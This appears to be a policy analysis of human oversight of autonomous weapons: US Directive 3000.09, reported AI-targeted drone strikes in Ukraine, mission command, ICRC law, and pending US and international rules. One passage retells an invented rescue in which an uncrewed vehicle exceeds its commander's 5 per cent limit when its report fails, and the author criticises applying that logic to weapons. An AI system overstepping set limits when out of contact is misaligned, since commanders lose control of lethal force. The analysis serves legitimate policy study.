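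The definition is weaker against accidents because it depends on what the designers *intend*, while the 2012 clause stated what the system must not do when the link was lost. If the tracker switches to another truck after the link fails, the drone can still count as semi-autonomous, since nobody intended the switch. The 2012 clause explicitly required designers to prevent it. Under the 2023 text it would be a possible failure, and designers must reduce the probability and consequences of unintended engagements "to acceptable levels". Testers could also check the clause simply by cutting the link and watching what the drone did. They can still run that test, but the directive no longer describes the result they should see.

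Neither version of the directive deals fully with outdated approvals, and neither sets a maximum age for them. Both count homing missiles that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous if procedures make it as likely as possible that the seeker will find only the selected targets when it switches on. That condition is easier to meet one minute after the last image than ten minutes after, when other trucks may have driven into view.

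The 2023 version also depends more on the link in another way. It exempts some autonomous defensive weapons from senior review if an operator supervises them, and the exemption now also covers networked defences that are not at the site they protect. The operator of such a defence may be far from the weapon and able to stop it only through the network. The definition requires a design that lets operators intervene, but the directive does not specify what the weapon should do when they cannot reach it.

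Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic compared the two versions soon after the new one appeared. Their comparison does not discuss the missing sentence, but it reports a Pentagon official's explanation of other changes. He said at a briefing that the drafters had removed the word "control" from one passage "for technical accuracy" and to focus on human judgment, and had changed "shall" to "will" to follow the department's style guide. His explanations are consistent with the drafters tidying the text without changing the policy. Human Rights Watch was less reassured, noting that the new version uses "sufficient confidence" where the old one used "ensure". The White House has ordered another revision of the directive, so the Pentagon could restore the clause.

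### Drones that look for their own targets

A weapon that searches for a new target after losing its link departs furthest from human review, because no person has seen what it attacks. The clearest reported case is a 2024 Ukrainian trial that Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone manufacturer, described to New Scientist. AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* repeats his account. The drones had no connection to their operators and sent no video, and he said they would kill everything they saw in the area.

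According to dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians*, ten quadcopters were to fly three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switch to a "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched for targets. Pilots flew other drones in afterwards to look, and Tom's Hardware quotes the resulting count as "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

The people who launched the drones had decided where and when to search. They could not check whether the area still held only Russian soldiers ten minutes later, and nobody could have stopped an attack on a soldier who was surrendering. The evidence is thin because it rests on the word of one manufacturer with a commercial interest in the technology, and the casualties were inferred from what the later drones found. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the trial as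 unconfirmed. Kokhanovskyy said his company had not repeated it.

Russia's best-known candidate is the V2U, a fixed-wing attack drone. It carries a Jetson Orin, a small computer that the American company Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports that Ukrainian military intelligence believes the V2U finds its way by comparing camera images with stored photographs of the terrain. This means it doesn't need satellite navigation, which Ukraine jams.

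This kind of navigation does not make a weapon autonomous under the US definition, because a drone can find its own way to a target that a person chose. Outlook India also distinguishes resisting jamming from selecting targets. Ukrainian air-defence experts told the New York Times that Russia had tested target selection on the V2U, but that some of the tests involved only the last mile.

The CSIS paper *Defining Autonomy* calls the V2U drone "fully autonomous" but also states that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy. The second claim uses a standard that requires a drone to plan its route, navigate, find and identify the target, and choose how to strike. The American definition requires only that a weapon select and engage targets by itself, so a crude drone could meet it and still fall well short of the CSIS standard. Another CSIS paper, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone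 Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, describes Russia as moving towards autonomous decisions "incrementally", which fits the mixed record of the tests.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two other people. Kramer reported the findings of a New York Times investigation in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*.

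Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) describes what experts believe are the first deaths that Russia has caused "without a human in the loop". Operators had programmed the drone, a mass-produced model called Molniya, to fly to a specific station. Ukrainian commanders and the experts who examined the wreckage believe that its software then picked the exact object to hit, probably the propane tanks. According to Bondar, this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

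The investigation's evidence varies in strength. The drone flew in a group of about five, none of which gave off radio signals, and the recovered drones had no antennas. The absence of radio proves little by itself, as El País acknowledges, because an ordinary autopilot can follow a programmed route without it. El País adds that such a drone would not need an Nvidia computer, and Bondar calls the computer the best proof that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. But a drone that navigates by comparing pictures of the ground could use the same computer without selecting any targets.

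The files on the computer are therefore more important than the computer. They were unencrypted, and Ukrainian officials said they found images of terrain and programming that showed which kinds of objects the drone had been trained to recognise and attack, including propane tanks. This is good evidence of target selection if the officials described it correctly. Nvidia confirmed only that its Jetson Orin appeared in the newspaper's photographs of recovered drones. Outlook India notes that the assessment comes from Ukrainian officials, specialists and forensic work, not from any public Russian confirmation.

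Experts also describe the same machine differently. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, told the newspaper that machines were deciding to attack. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called the drone a preprogrammed tool that had learned in virtual reality to track specific objects.

In American terms, the answer depends on what counts as the target. If it was the petrol station, a person selected it, and the software only chose the point of impact, much as a homing missile does. If it was the tanks, the operators supplied a location and a class of object, and the software selected the target. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) calls the targeting system autonomous, which fits the second reading. The operators' instruction was much narrower than the instruction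 in the Ukrainian trial, where the drones could attack anything they recognised in an area.

The drone never had a link, so strictly this was not a case of a lost one. It was designed to fly the whole way without the contact that jamming would otherwise have cut off near the target. Bubynets was running for her life as the drone came down, and no operator could have seen her and turned it away. It is far from certain that an operator would have done so, since people had chosen to send the drone to a civilian petrol station.

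Ukraine has also continued to test such weapons. Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently been dismissed as defence minister, told the New York Times in July that Ukraine had tried a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. He said it had killed no civilians. If its drones also flew without a link, that claim depends on what Ukraine could observe afterwards.

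## Whether a decision made before launch can replace approval at the time

Commanders who send out a drone without a communications link have to make every decision before it takes off. *Pre-authorisation* means approving attacks before launch, within stated limits on target, area and time. Navies did something similar long before AI, because an officer who lays a sea mine approves in advance the sinking of any ship that touches it. In 1907 governments banned drifting contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour of leaving the control of the people who laid them.

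In the imagined strike, the reviewer looked at a photograph of one vehicle and approved an attack on it. If the brigade expected heavy jamming, its commander could instead approve attacks on any rocket launcher within five kilometres of the farm for the next half-hour. That approval would cover vehicles that nobody had seen, including any tractor that the software mistook for a launcher. The commander would still be making a human judgement, but it would be about what the weapon was likely to meet.

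### Mission command

Armies had to act without reliable communications long before radio jamming existed. In the nineteenth century the Prussian army developed *Auftragstaktik*, from which today's mission command derives. The superior explains the operation's purpose, the method in outline and the result he wants, which together make up the *commander's intent*. Subordinates then work out the details. Suppose a lieutenant has orders to hold a bridge so that her brigade can cross a river. If the enemy destroys the bridge, she can look for a ford without radioing for new orders, because she knows the brigade needs to cross.

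Hepworth and colleagues argue that this tradition clashes with *meaningful human control*, a phrase that appears in many proposals for regulating autonomous weapons. They take it to mean that an operator directly oversees a system's actions and can intervene. This requires a communications link, which an enemy can attack, and it slows down a system whose main advantage may be speed. It also fits poorly with the way armed forces assign responsibility through the chain of command. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* describes how political leaders can use good links to run small engagements from far away, which may harm the operation.

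Their alternative is *meaningful human command*, in which the commander gives a machine the intent and the limits, and the machine chooses how to act within them. Devitt proposed an earlier version in 2023 that drew on the instructions patients write in advance about their medical care. A commander may face the same difficulty as a patient, who can wrongly predict the circumstances in which doctors will apply her instructions.

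Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their proposal with an invented rescue. A soldier needs surgery, but enemy air defences keep aircraft away, so the commander sends him to hospital on an uncrewed ground vehicle. Its software offers a fast route over open ground, a slow one through steep terrain with good cover, and a partly covered one in between. The commander chooses the partly covered route and puts concealment before speed. If a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time, the vehicle must report back with a recommendation.

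Dust on the track makes the vehicle easier to see, so it slows down. This adds 2 to 3 per cent and needs no permission. Then a fallen tree blocks the way, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a message, but the message fails because the vehicle is in a communications dead zone. It takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves the detour partway through.

The story presents this as initiative that a good human subordinate would show. But exceeding the limit delayed the wounded soldier only a little. If a munition followed a convoy beyond its boundary because it could not reach headquarters, later approval could not undo the deaths it caused. Hepworth and colleagues use a rescue as their example, even though they list the intent to harm as something that sets military robots apart from others.

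They also rate how far machines can meet the principles of mission command and compare their answers with those Robert Bunker gave in 2020.

| Can a machine meet this principle? | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | Partly | Yes, as "functional confidence" |
| Commander's intent | Partly | Yes |
| Mission orders | Partly | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Partly | Yes, within functional bounds |
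| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |

Four of the six ratings have risen since 2020, but much of the basis for the change is the rescue story, in which the vehicle interprets its orders correctly because Hepworth and colleagues wrote it that way. The table is therefore better evidence of what a machine would need to do than of what any existing machine can do.

AI can also support mission command when the subordinate is a person. In a scene from *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, AI picks out the information that a Ukrainian named Shevchenko needs. Shevchenko then takes the initiative and requests a strike through Delta while analysts at headquarters are still studying the wider battlefield.

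### Guided missiles and jammed links

Horowitz compares a hypothetical future air-to-air missile with today's radar-guided missiles. In his example, a commander has authorised the use of force in a battle without communications. An operator fires the missile, which then switches on its seeker, looks for a target with image-recognition software and attacks. Nobody can overrule it after launch, but operators can't be sure of overruling a radar-guided missile either, and few people say that firing one lacks human judgement. Horowitz thinks the new missile differs only in having a smarter seeker.

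This is a good argument against demanding continuous control of every weapon, but it becomes weaker as seekers improve, because commanders can then send weapons further, for longer and with a vaguer idea of what they will find. A pilot who fires at a radar blip has a particular aircraft in mind. Horowitz also considers an uncrewed aircraft with orders to find and attack enemy bombers, which he calls a harder case, and an autonomous tank, which he expects to need much more human oversight. His rule of thumb is that autonomy is easier to justify on a "cleaner" battlefield.

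CSIS reports that drones carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine. If those drones all needed a radio link for each decision, an enemy who could jam them all would stop about four-fifths of an army's strikes without shooting down a drone. Fibre-optic drones and last-stage guidance reduce the share of strikes that jamming can stop, but last-stage guidance also transfers a little control to software.

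In *The autonomous battlefield and why the U.S. military isn't ready for it*, Petraeus and Flanagan write that electronic warfare is already cutting the links between operators and machines, and that the side that waits for human approval before acting "will lose". Petraeus is a retired general who commanded US forces in Iraq and Afghanistan. The Cipher Brief's *Autonomy on the Battlefield* adds that autonomous systems can keep pressure on an enemy when human operators would have to rest. It argues that commanders remain responsible for the mission and will accept this risk because they cannot win without such systems.

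Both articles are convincing about fast battles between armed forces whose communications are jammed. But many targets do not require that speed, and attacking the wrong targets quickly gives an army no advantage.

### What a commander has to foresee

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to uphold the laws of war, accepts that the legal decision about an autonomous weapon comes before launch. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the attack begins when a person activates the weapon, since no human choice comes later. This makes the decision harder, because the commander must be satisfied that every strike the weapon might carry out would be lawful, whatever triggers it, anywhere in the weapon's area and at any time while it is active. The commander must also allow for foreseeable changes after launch.

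Deciding before launch is feasible for some targets. A tank or a warship is a military objective *by nature*, meaning that it contributes to military action because of what it is. A hotel is one only while troops are using it, and a civilian lorry only while it carries soldiers to the front. An hour later the same lorry may be carrying refugees, and a weapon that recognises it by shape cannot detect the change. The ICRC would therefore restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature.

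It would rule out all autonomous attacks on people. A soldier laying down his rifle to surrender can look to a sensor like one bending to pick a rifle up. Even a white flag is ambiguous, because some countries regard it as a surrender and others as a request to talk. Someone wounded seconds earlier may have become a protected person without moving. A commander who activates the weapon half an hour in advance cannot judge any of this.

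The balance between civilian harm and military advantage can also change while a weapon is in flight. If it becomes clear that an attack would be unlawful, the attackers must do everything feasible to cancel or suspend it. The ICRC concludes that instructions given in advance are not enough on their own. It adds that using a weapon that cannot be stopped does not excuse commanders. If they could have used one that allowed a person to intervene, the law may have required them to.

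Many governments read their obligations less strictly, and the ICRC acknowledges that states disagree about which limits follow from existing law. It proposes a new treaty that would ban unpredictable weapons and weapons that target people. Human Rights Watch supports similar bans and defends the word "control" because the term covers both the mental judgement and the physical act needed to prevent harm. Pre-authorisation provides the judgement, but nobody can perform the act once the communications link is lost.

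The ICRC and Horowitz agree more than their language suggests. Where a user cannot intervene, the ICRC asks for a reliable mechanism that destroys or disables the weapon, rather than demanding a working link in every case. It also wants such weapons kept away from civilians, a restriction that resembles Horowitz's clean battlefield. But Horowitz would leave the limits to commanders, testers and lawyers, while the ICRC wants binding rules. He also does not share the ICRC's absolute objection to autonomous attacks on people, and only finds accurate attacks on ships and aircraft easier to imagine than on people.

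### Whether a machine can understand intent

Suppose a commander orders a unit to stop vehicles from reaching a bridge. A sergeant would let an ambulance through without being told, because she understands that the purpose is to stop enemy reinforcements. A drone has only the exceptions that somebody thought of in advance, so somebody has to anticipate ambulances, fire engines, and a farmer's van with a wounded child in the back.

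*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies at the US National Defense University, concludes that current systems cannot accurately interpret intent or assess the moral weight of their actions. It recommends that people remain able to monitor, redirect and stop these systems. People misread orders too, and fear or anger can lead soldiers to commit crimes that a machine would not. But a sergeant can refuse an unlawful order, and a court can punish her if she carries one out.

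Hepworth and colleagues write that researchers have so far measured shared understanding only from the human side, while the machine's understanding is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined". They propose that designers shape the machine's choices with constraints and preferences instead of trying to predict what it will do. They say such prediction may be impossible in some circumstances.

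The ICRC regards using a weapon whose effects the user cannot predict as the same as firing blind. A commander does not predict every move of a human lieutenant either, as Hepworth and colleagues might reply, but he has trained with her and can ask what she would do about an ambulance. Until testers can put equivalent questions to a machine and rely on the answers, those who compare it to a trusted subordinate are assuming it has earned similar trust, which they still need to prove.

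According to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons because it considers today's models too unreliable for lethal decisions, and the Pentagon replied that private companies should not dictate how the military operates. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and two federal courts applying different rules have since reached opposite conclusions about the label, according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

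### Military reasons to keep a link

Schwencke (2026), in *For the U.S., the autonomous battlefield must have a tether*, argues that the preference for keeping a person on the loop is practical as well as moral. A commander whose troops advance faster than planned needs to call back the drones searching the ground ahead of them. He may also want to redirect a munition towards a better target, or find out whether one hit anything before he sends another. If the two sides agree a ceasefire while 50 drones are in the air without communication links, he can only wait for their batteries to run out.

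Links also help prevent escalation. Hvylya's *Petraeus Reveals the Real Autonomous Warfare Problem Hiding Behind the Drone Hype* reports Petraeus and Flanagan's warning that one side's autonomous attacks could trigger the other side's autonomous defences within minutes. Officers on either side would then need a way to stop their own weapons, even if they were willing to launch them without one.

An operator can keep a communication link to a drone and still prepare to lose it. The drone can carry limits that apply throughout the flight, and the operator can narrow or cancel them whenever a message gets through. The drone can receive these messages without transmitting and revealing its position. Hepworth and colleagues list communication among the three main requirements of even meaningful human command. The commander has to learn what the machine can do before giving it orders, and the machine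 has to confirm the orders it receives.

### A radar, a ship and a town

Three cases show when a decision before launch can be enough.

A commander plans to destroy an air-defence radar on a fenced hilltop with a missile that will fly for ten minutes. An image from that morning shows the radar in place and no houses within a kilometre. The radar is military by nature, it cannot move, and the people most likely to be beside it are its crew. A reviewer watching the flight would rarely see anything that changed the decision, so losing the link to the missile would do little harm. Under US definitions, the missile is a semi-autonomous weapon because a person chose that particular radar.

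The approval depends on the image from that morning. The school in Minab was also a fixed target, but its database entry was years out of date. The missile also needs a boundary beyond which it disables itself. During the Kosovo war in April 1999, a missile that NATO had fired at a Yugoslav radar flew on into Bulgaria and hit a house on the edge of Sofia. With such a boundary, it might at least have come down without exploding.

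If the commander instead sends a munition to circle for an hour and attack any radar that switches on, he has to know which other radars are in the area, because weather stations and airports have them too. The ICRC accepts that, when he weighs the attack, he may count what each destroyed radar contributes to a wider assault on the air defences, as long as that assault has defined limits.

A ship's radar mounted 20 metres above the water can first detect a missile flying at 5 metres when it is about 28 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second, the missile arrives in just over a minute and a half. If eight come together, one officer has about 11 seconds for each. The ship's Phalanx gun reaches only about 1.5 kilometres, which the missile crosses in five seconds, so approving each burst would be pointless.

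The crew can decide in advance with some confidence because few civilian objects fly low and fast straight at a warship. The approval lasts for minutes, and the gun covers a small area. The operator is also on board, connected to the gun by a cable that a distant jammer cannot block, and can switch it off as soon as the attack ends. The case therefore supports supervised autonomy more than operating without a link.

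Even on the open sea, a weapon set to fire automatically can encounter situations its operators did not expect. In February 1991, the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett, in automatic mode, fired at radar-reflecting chaff that the battleship USS Missouri had released as a decoy, and several rounds hit the Missouri. Approval by a person does not guarantee a correct decision in such conditions either. In 1988, the crew of USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

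**A drone searching a town for an hour.** This drone has orders to find and attack military trucks. Suppose that in an hour it sees five of them and 600 civilian vehicles. Its software recognises 95 per cent of the military trucks and mistakes 1 per cent of the civilian vehicles for them. On average it will flag

5 × 0.95 = 4.75 military trucks

600 × 0.01 = 6 civilian vehicles

Software that correctly classifies about 99 per cent of civilian vehicles can still flag more civilian vehicles than military ones where civilian vehicles greatly outnumber military ones. In a desert with five military trucks and ten civilian ones, the same software would flag, on average, 4.75 military trucks and 0.1 civilian ones. The commander therefore needs to know how many similar-looking vehicles are in the area, which a test of the software cannot establish.

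With the same numbers, the drone can examine only five civilian vehicles if the chance of a false alarm is to stay below 5 per cent. At ten vehicles a minute, it would have to stop searching after 30 seconds. Software with a tenth of the error rate would allow five minutes, and an hour would require an error rate of about 1 in 12,000. Real errors also come in clusters, since software that mistakes one green delivery van for an army truck will probably make the same mistake with the rest of the fleet.

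Even perfect recognition would not be enough, because a correctly identified army truck may be parked outside a clinic, carrying wounded soldiers or taking civilians out of the town. The person launching the drone cannot assess the harm around a truck whose location is still unknown.

| Case | How well can the commander foresee the scene? | How long must the approval last? | Who else may be there? | Is a decision before launch enough? |
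|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile at a fixed radar | Well, with a recent image | Ten minutes | Probably only the crew | Usually |
| Ship defending itself | Fairly well, within a small area | Minutes at a time | Friendly ships and aircraft | Yes, with an operator on board |
| Drone searching a town | Poorly | An hour | Thousands of civilians | No |

Changing the facts can reverse these answers. A radar at an airport may guide airliners as well as fighters. A warship in a narrow strait may have ferries behind the missile it is shooting at. A drone that spends only five minutes searching an evacuated village for tanks would be much closer to the radar case than to the town case.

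### Limits that planning software should enforce

Commanders set these conditions in mission-planning software, so its design affects how carefully they think about each one. Hvylya's account of the Petraeus and Flanagan essay lists what a commander has to specify: geographic boundaries, time limits, target criteria, abort conditions and the weapon's behaviour when communications fail. The software should refuse to release a mission while any of these is blank, and should not fill the blanks with permissive defaults. It should also require a maximum number of strikes, so that a drone with four missiles and permission for one attack can repeat a mistake only if somebody renews the permission.

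The target menu for weapons that may lose their link should contain only objects that are military by nature. An officer who wants to attack a lorry, a building in temporary military use or a person should have to choose a method that includes approval at the time. Seeing which available weapons allow a late abort would also help her meet the duty to choose the safer option where feasible.

The software could also do the calculation from the town example, using recent images to estimate how many vehicles resemble the target and combining that with the tested error rate to show the chance of a mistaken attack. If the commander lengthened the search, the displayed chance would rise. A commander who wants to exceed the permitted chance would need approval from a more senior officer. The estimate will be rough, particularly where the enemy uses decoys, so the software should show the date of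 the images and the conditions in which engineers measured the error rate.

Some limits must stay fixed during the flight. The vehicle in the rescue story gained freedom when its message failed, which may be sensible for choosing a road to a hospital, but a weapon that loses its link should have the same permissions as before or fewer. Programmers can separate the weapon's preferences from its fixed limits. It may adjust its route, speed and height, but not the target type, boundary, expiry time or number of strikes, even if an exception seems to serve the commander's purpose.

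The weapon also has to be able to check whether it is within its limits. A drone cannot reliably stay inside a boundary if it cannot determine its position, and an enemy who jams its radio may also feed it false satellite positions. If its sources of position disagree by more than a set distance, the drone should act as if it has left the permitted area, and stop attacking. When the time limit expires, it should disable its warhead, with a second mechanism in case the first fails.

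## Which of these requirements are in force, and how they are tested

No published US rule requires planning software to hold back a mission until the commander has filled in every limit. The existing rules differ in force. International law and acts of Congress bind the armed forces. A Pentagon directive also binds officers and officials, but the department can change it itself. Bills and draft treaties are not yet binding. The published rules do not address some points that determine whether a review works, such as the age of the evidence.

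The legal duty to call off an attack that has plainly become unlawful applies only as far as is feasible. The duty therefore requires less of a force with poor communication links, and it sets no standard for those links.

### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 contains the most detailed American rules. Besides its general requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment", it requires controls that trained operators readily understand and that show which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. The interface must also give feedback on the system's status and let operators switch functions on and off by a clear procedure. An interface could meet these requirements without showing a photograph of the target or the date it was taken. Feedback on status might include a warning that the link has slowed down, but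 the directive does not require one.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary responsible for research at the first approval and the one responsible for acquisition at the second. Before development, the officials verify that the design allows human judgement. Before fielding, they verify that this has been demonstrated with the actual interface, training and procedures, and that tests covered possible enemy action. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms or intended targets later change substantially.

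Just Security infers from these rules that the Pentagon does not currently authorise any offensive fully autonomous weapon, though the department has not confirmed this. The directive does not ban them, but it requires approval.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review unless they also have an autonomous mode. They must still meet the general design and testing requirements, but the three officials do not check whether they do. The review therefore does not cover the arrangement most people imagine when they hear "human in the loop".

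The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. The waiver covers the review and its checklist, but not the general duty to allow human judgement. A weapon could therefore enter service without any senior official having checked that it meets this duty. A law passed in December 2024 requires yearly reports to Congress on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

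### Whether targeting software is part of a weapon

In the imagined strike, the directive clearly applies to the munition. It does not apply to the reconnaissance drone, because it excludes unarmed platforms. Whether it covers the headquarters program that recommended the attack depends on what counts as a weapon system.

The directive refers to the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms, which defines a weapon system as one or more weapons together with the related equipment, personnel and services they need to be self-sufficient. Read broadly, this definition includes the headquarters program as related equipment, since the munition cannot find a launcher without it. A narrow reading excludes the program because it serves many weapons and an officer could send the munition a target without using it. The narrow reading is more natural for software like Maven, which also does work unconnected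 with any particular weapon.

Maven would skip senior review whether or not it counted as part of a semi-autonomous weapon. If it did count, the rules on interfaces, operator training and realistic testing would apply to it. Otherwise, the main published policy is the five ethical principles for military AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2020. These require AI to be "traceable" and "governable", among other things, but they are too general to determine what a targeting officer should see.

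Just Security expects the problem to grow. Future weapons may belong to a network of platforms in which much of the autonomy lies outside the weapon. A policy that starts from the weapon would then miss the software that makes most of the choices.

### The revision that the White House ordered

In June 2026, the White House issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which ordered an update to Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. The memorandum's aim, as quoted by Just Security, is to "responsibly accelerate the use of AI" in intelligence and war.

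The 90 days ended in September. The revision was still unpublished late that month, and no new text seems to have become public by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished a version without releasing it. A law of December 2023 requires it to notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of changing the directive, so legislators could know about a new version before the public does.

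A revision of the directive could settle the status of targeting software and restore the clause on lost communications that the 2023 version dropped. It could also loosen the senior review, which the order to accelerate makes more likely. Just Security, however, advises keeping the directive and tightening its definitions.

### The 2027 defence bill

The strongest proposals for American law are in the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act, which the committee finished on 10 June. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that the draft would write the directive's standard of human judgment and its review process into law. The Pentagon could then no longer drop them by itself.

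Under the draft, human judgment requires that operators be able to supervise the system and to intervene or end its operation, with a fail-safe that allows manual control. The system must also give them adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The requirement for monitoring data comes closest, among these American texts, to a legal requirement for an evidence path. Its effect would depend on the meaning of "adequate", which might be live video or a single line of text. The requirement for manual control raises a harder problem, because nobody can take over a munition whose link an enemy has jammed. A strict reading would rule out weapons that keep flying without a link, while a looser one would require manual control only while the link lasts.

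The committee largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. That may be why the Republican majority supported the text, which closely follows a bill from the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The text would prohibit AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, but it omits another senator's proposed ban on using AI for nuclear targeting.

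None of this was law by the end of November. Disputes over total defence spending and renewed military action against Iran had made the whole bill's future uncertain, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform* reports that negotiators were still working on a common text for the House and Senate. Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle the bill and the defence budget at the same time, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. If the negotiators drop the AI provisions, supporters of those provisions will have another chance. The Democrats won both chambers in November, and Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) lists Reed as next in line to chair the Senate committee from January.

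The table sorts the main requirements by their status in the United States at the start of December 2026.

| What human review needs | Status |
|---|---|
| Calling off an attack that has plainly become unlawful, where feasible | Binding international law |
| Weapons designed to allow appropriate human judgement | Pentagon policy; proposed as law |
| Understandable controls and feedback on status | Pentagon policy, for weapon systems |
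| A way to end an attack that is under way | Pentagon policy for operator-supervised weapons; proposed more widely |
| Monitoring data for operators | Proposed |
| Records of how the system chose each target | Proposed; current policy asks only for technology and data sources that staff can audit |
| A maximum age for evidence | Absent from published rules |
| A minimum time for each review | Absent from published rules |
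| A standard for how often evidence must get through jamming | Absent from published rules |

Classified orders may fill some of the gaps in the last three rows. The published rules do not require a commander to choose a number for each kind of target, so a weapon could meet the directive's interface rules while its operator looked at a photograph several years old. A single number would not suit every strike, because a bunker allows more time for review than a missile does.

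### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so one government can block a rule that all the others want.

In September 2026 a group of government experts produced a text for the convention's review conference. The final version reportedly left out a clause on human review of AI-selected targets. This gap is similar to the one in the American directive, because software can select a target long before a weapon is involved. Without such a clause, a future agreement could regulate the munition in the imagined strike but not the program that recommended the launcher as a target.

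The conference met from 16 to 20 November. Travers (2026), in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*, had described its task as discussing what could become the basis of an international instrument. In the early hours of 21 November, the delegates agreed to spend two years developing such an instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). They did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. The experts will recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol or something weaker.

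Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted governments to conclude one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the lack of a mandate to negotiate and pointed out that in October, 163 states in a General Assembly committee had called for negotiations. That committee decides by majority vote, which shows how many governments want a treaty but cannot make the others join one.

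The result is a commitment to continue drafting. It does not require any armed force to change how it reviews targets before the end of 2028, and even then, a definition limited to autonomous weapons would not cover most decision-support systems.

### Britain, NATO and China

Britain's policy covers more than weapons. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, which the Ministry of Defence published in 2022, rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". The ministry accepts that people can exercise control through limits they set beforehand, without live supervision. In 2024 it issued *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, internal instructions for AI across the department that make named senior officers responsible for the ethical risks of AI in their parts of the organisation.

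The British instructions have an advantage over the American directive because they also apply to systems that are not weapons. They would cover the digital targeting web that Britain plans to finish in 2027, whether or not it counts as a weapon. But the British term "context-appropriate" is as flexible as the American "appropriate", and the published policy sets no limits on delay or on the age of an image.

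NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021 and kept them when it revised its AI strategy in 2024. The governability principle calls for appropriate human-machine interaction and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Like the British rules, the principles apply to AI in general, so they cover the version of Maven at NATO's operational headquarters. But most of the weapons belong to member states, and each state applies the principles through its own procedures.

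China has published diplomatic positions but no equivalent of Directive 3000.09 for its own forces. In a 2022 working paper for the Geneva talks, it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons with five features: they are lethal, work without any human control throughout the task, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five, the ban would cover hardly any real weapons, and adding a way to switch a weapon off would be enough to exempt it.

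The same paper describes acceptable weapons as always under human control and says people must be able to suspend them at any time. Taken literally, this is stricter than American policy, because it requires a decision path that works throughout the flight. A drone that continues to its target after jamming cuts the link would not meet this standard. It is not publicly known whether the Chinese armed forces apply it to their own drones, so the paper is better evidence of China's negotiating position than of its practice.

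### How the rules reach the people who buy software

Officials who buy targeting software have to turn general principles into plans and contracts. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined whether the Pentagon's rules cover how to do this. They studied the Software Acquisition Pathway, the department's main procedure for buying software, and about 20 related instructions and guides.

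They traced an imaginary purchase through the real rules. The invented program, "Targeting AI", combines camera images, radar and intercepted signals and recommends targets to a human operator. It must run near the front line over unreliable communication links. They also traced an ordinary program that plans fuel-efficient flights. If the rules were vague for Targeting AI but not for the flight planner, the cause would be AI rather than the procedure in general.

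Lugo and Davis rated the guidance for each program on five problems: data, testing, cybersecurity, maintenance and human oversight. They rated it "explicit" if it gave a direct instruction, such as a required document or a trigger for a decision. They rated it "partial" if it was relevant but too vague for different offices to apply in the same way, and "absent" if there was none. For Targeting AI, the guidance was explicit on testing and partial on the other four problems.

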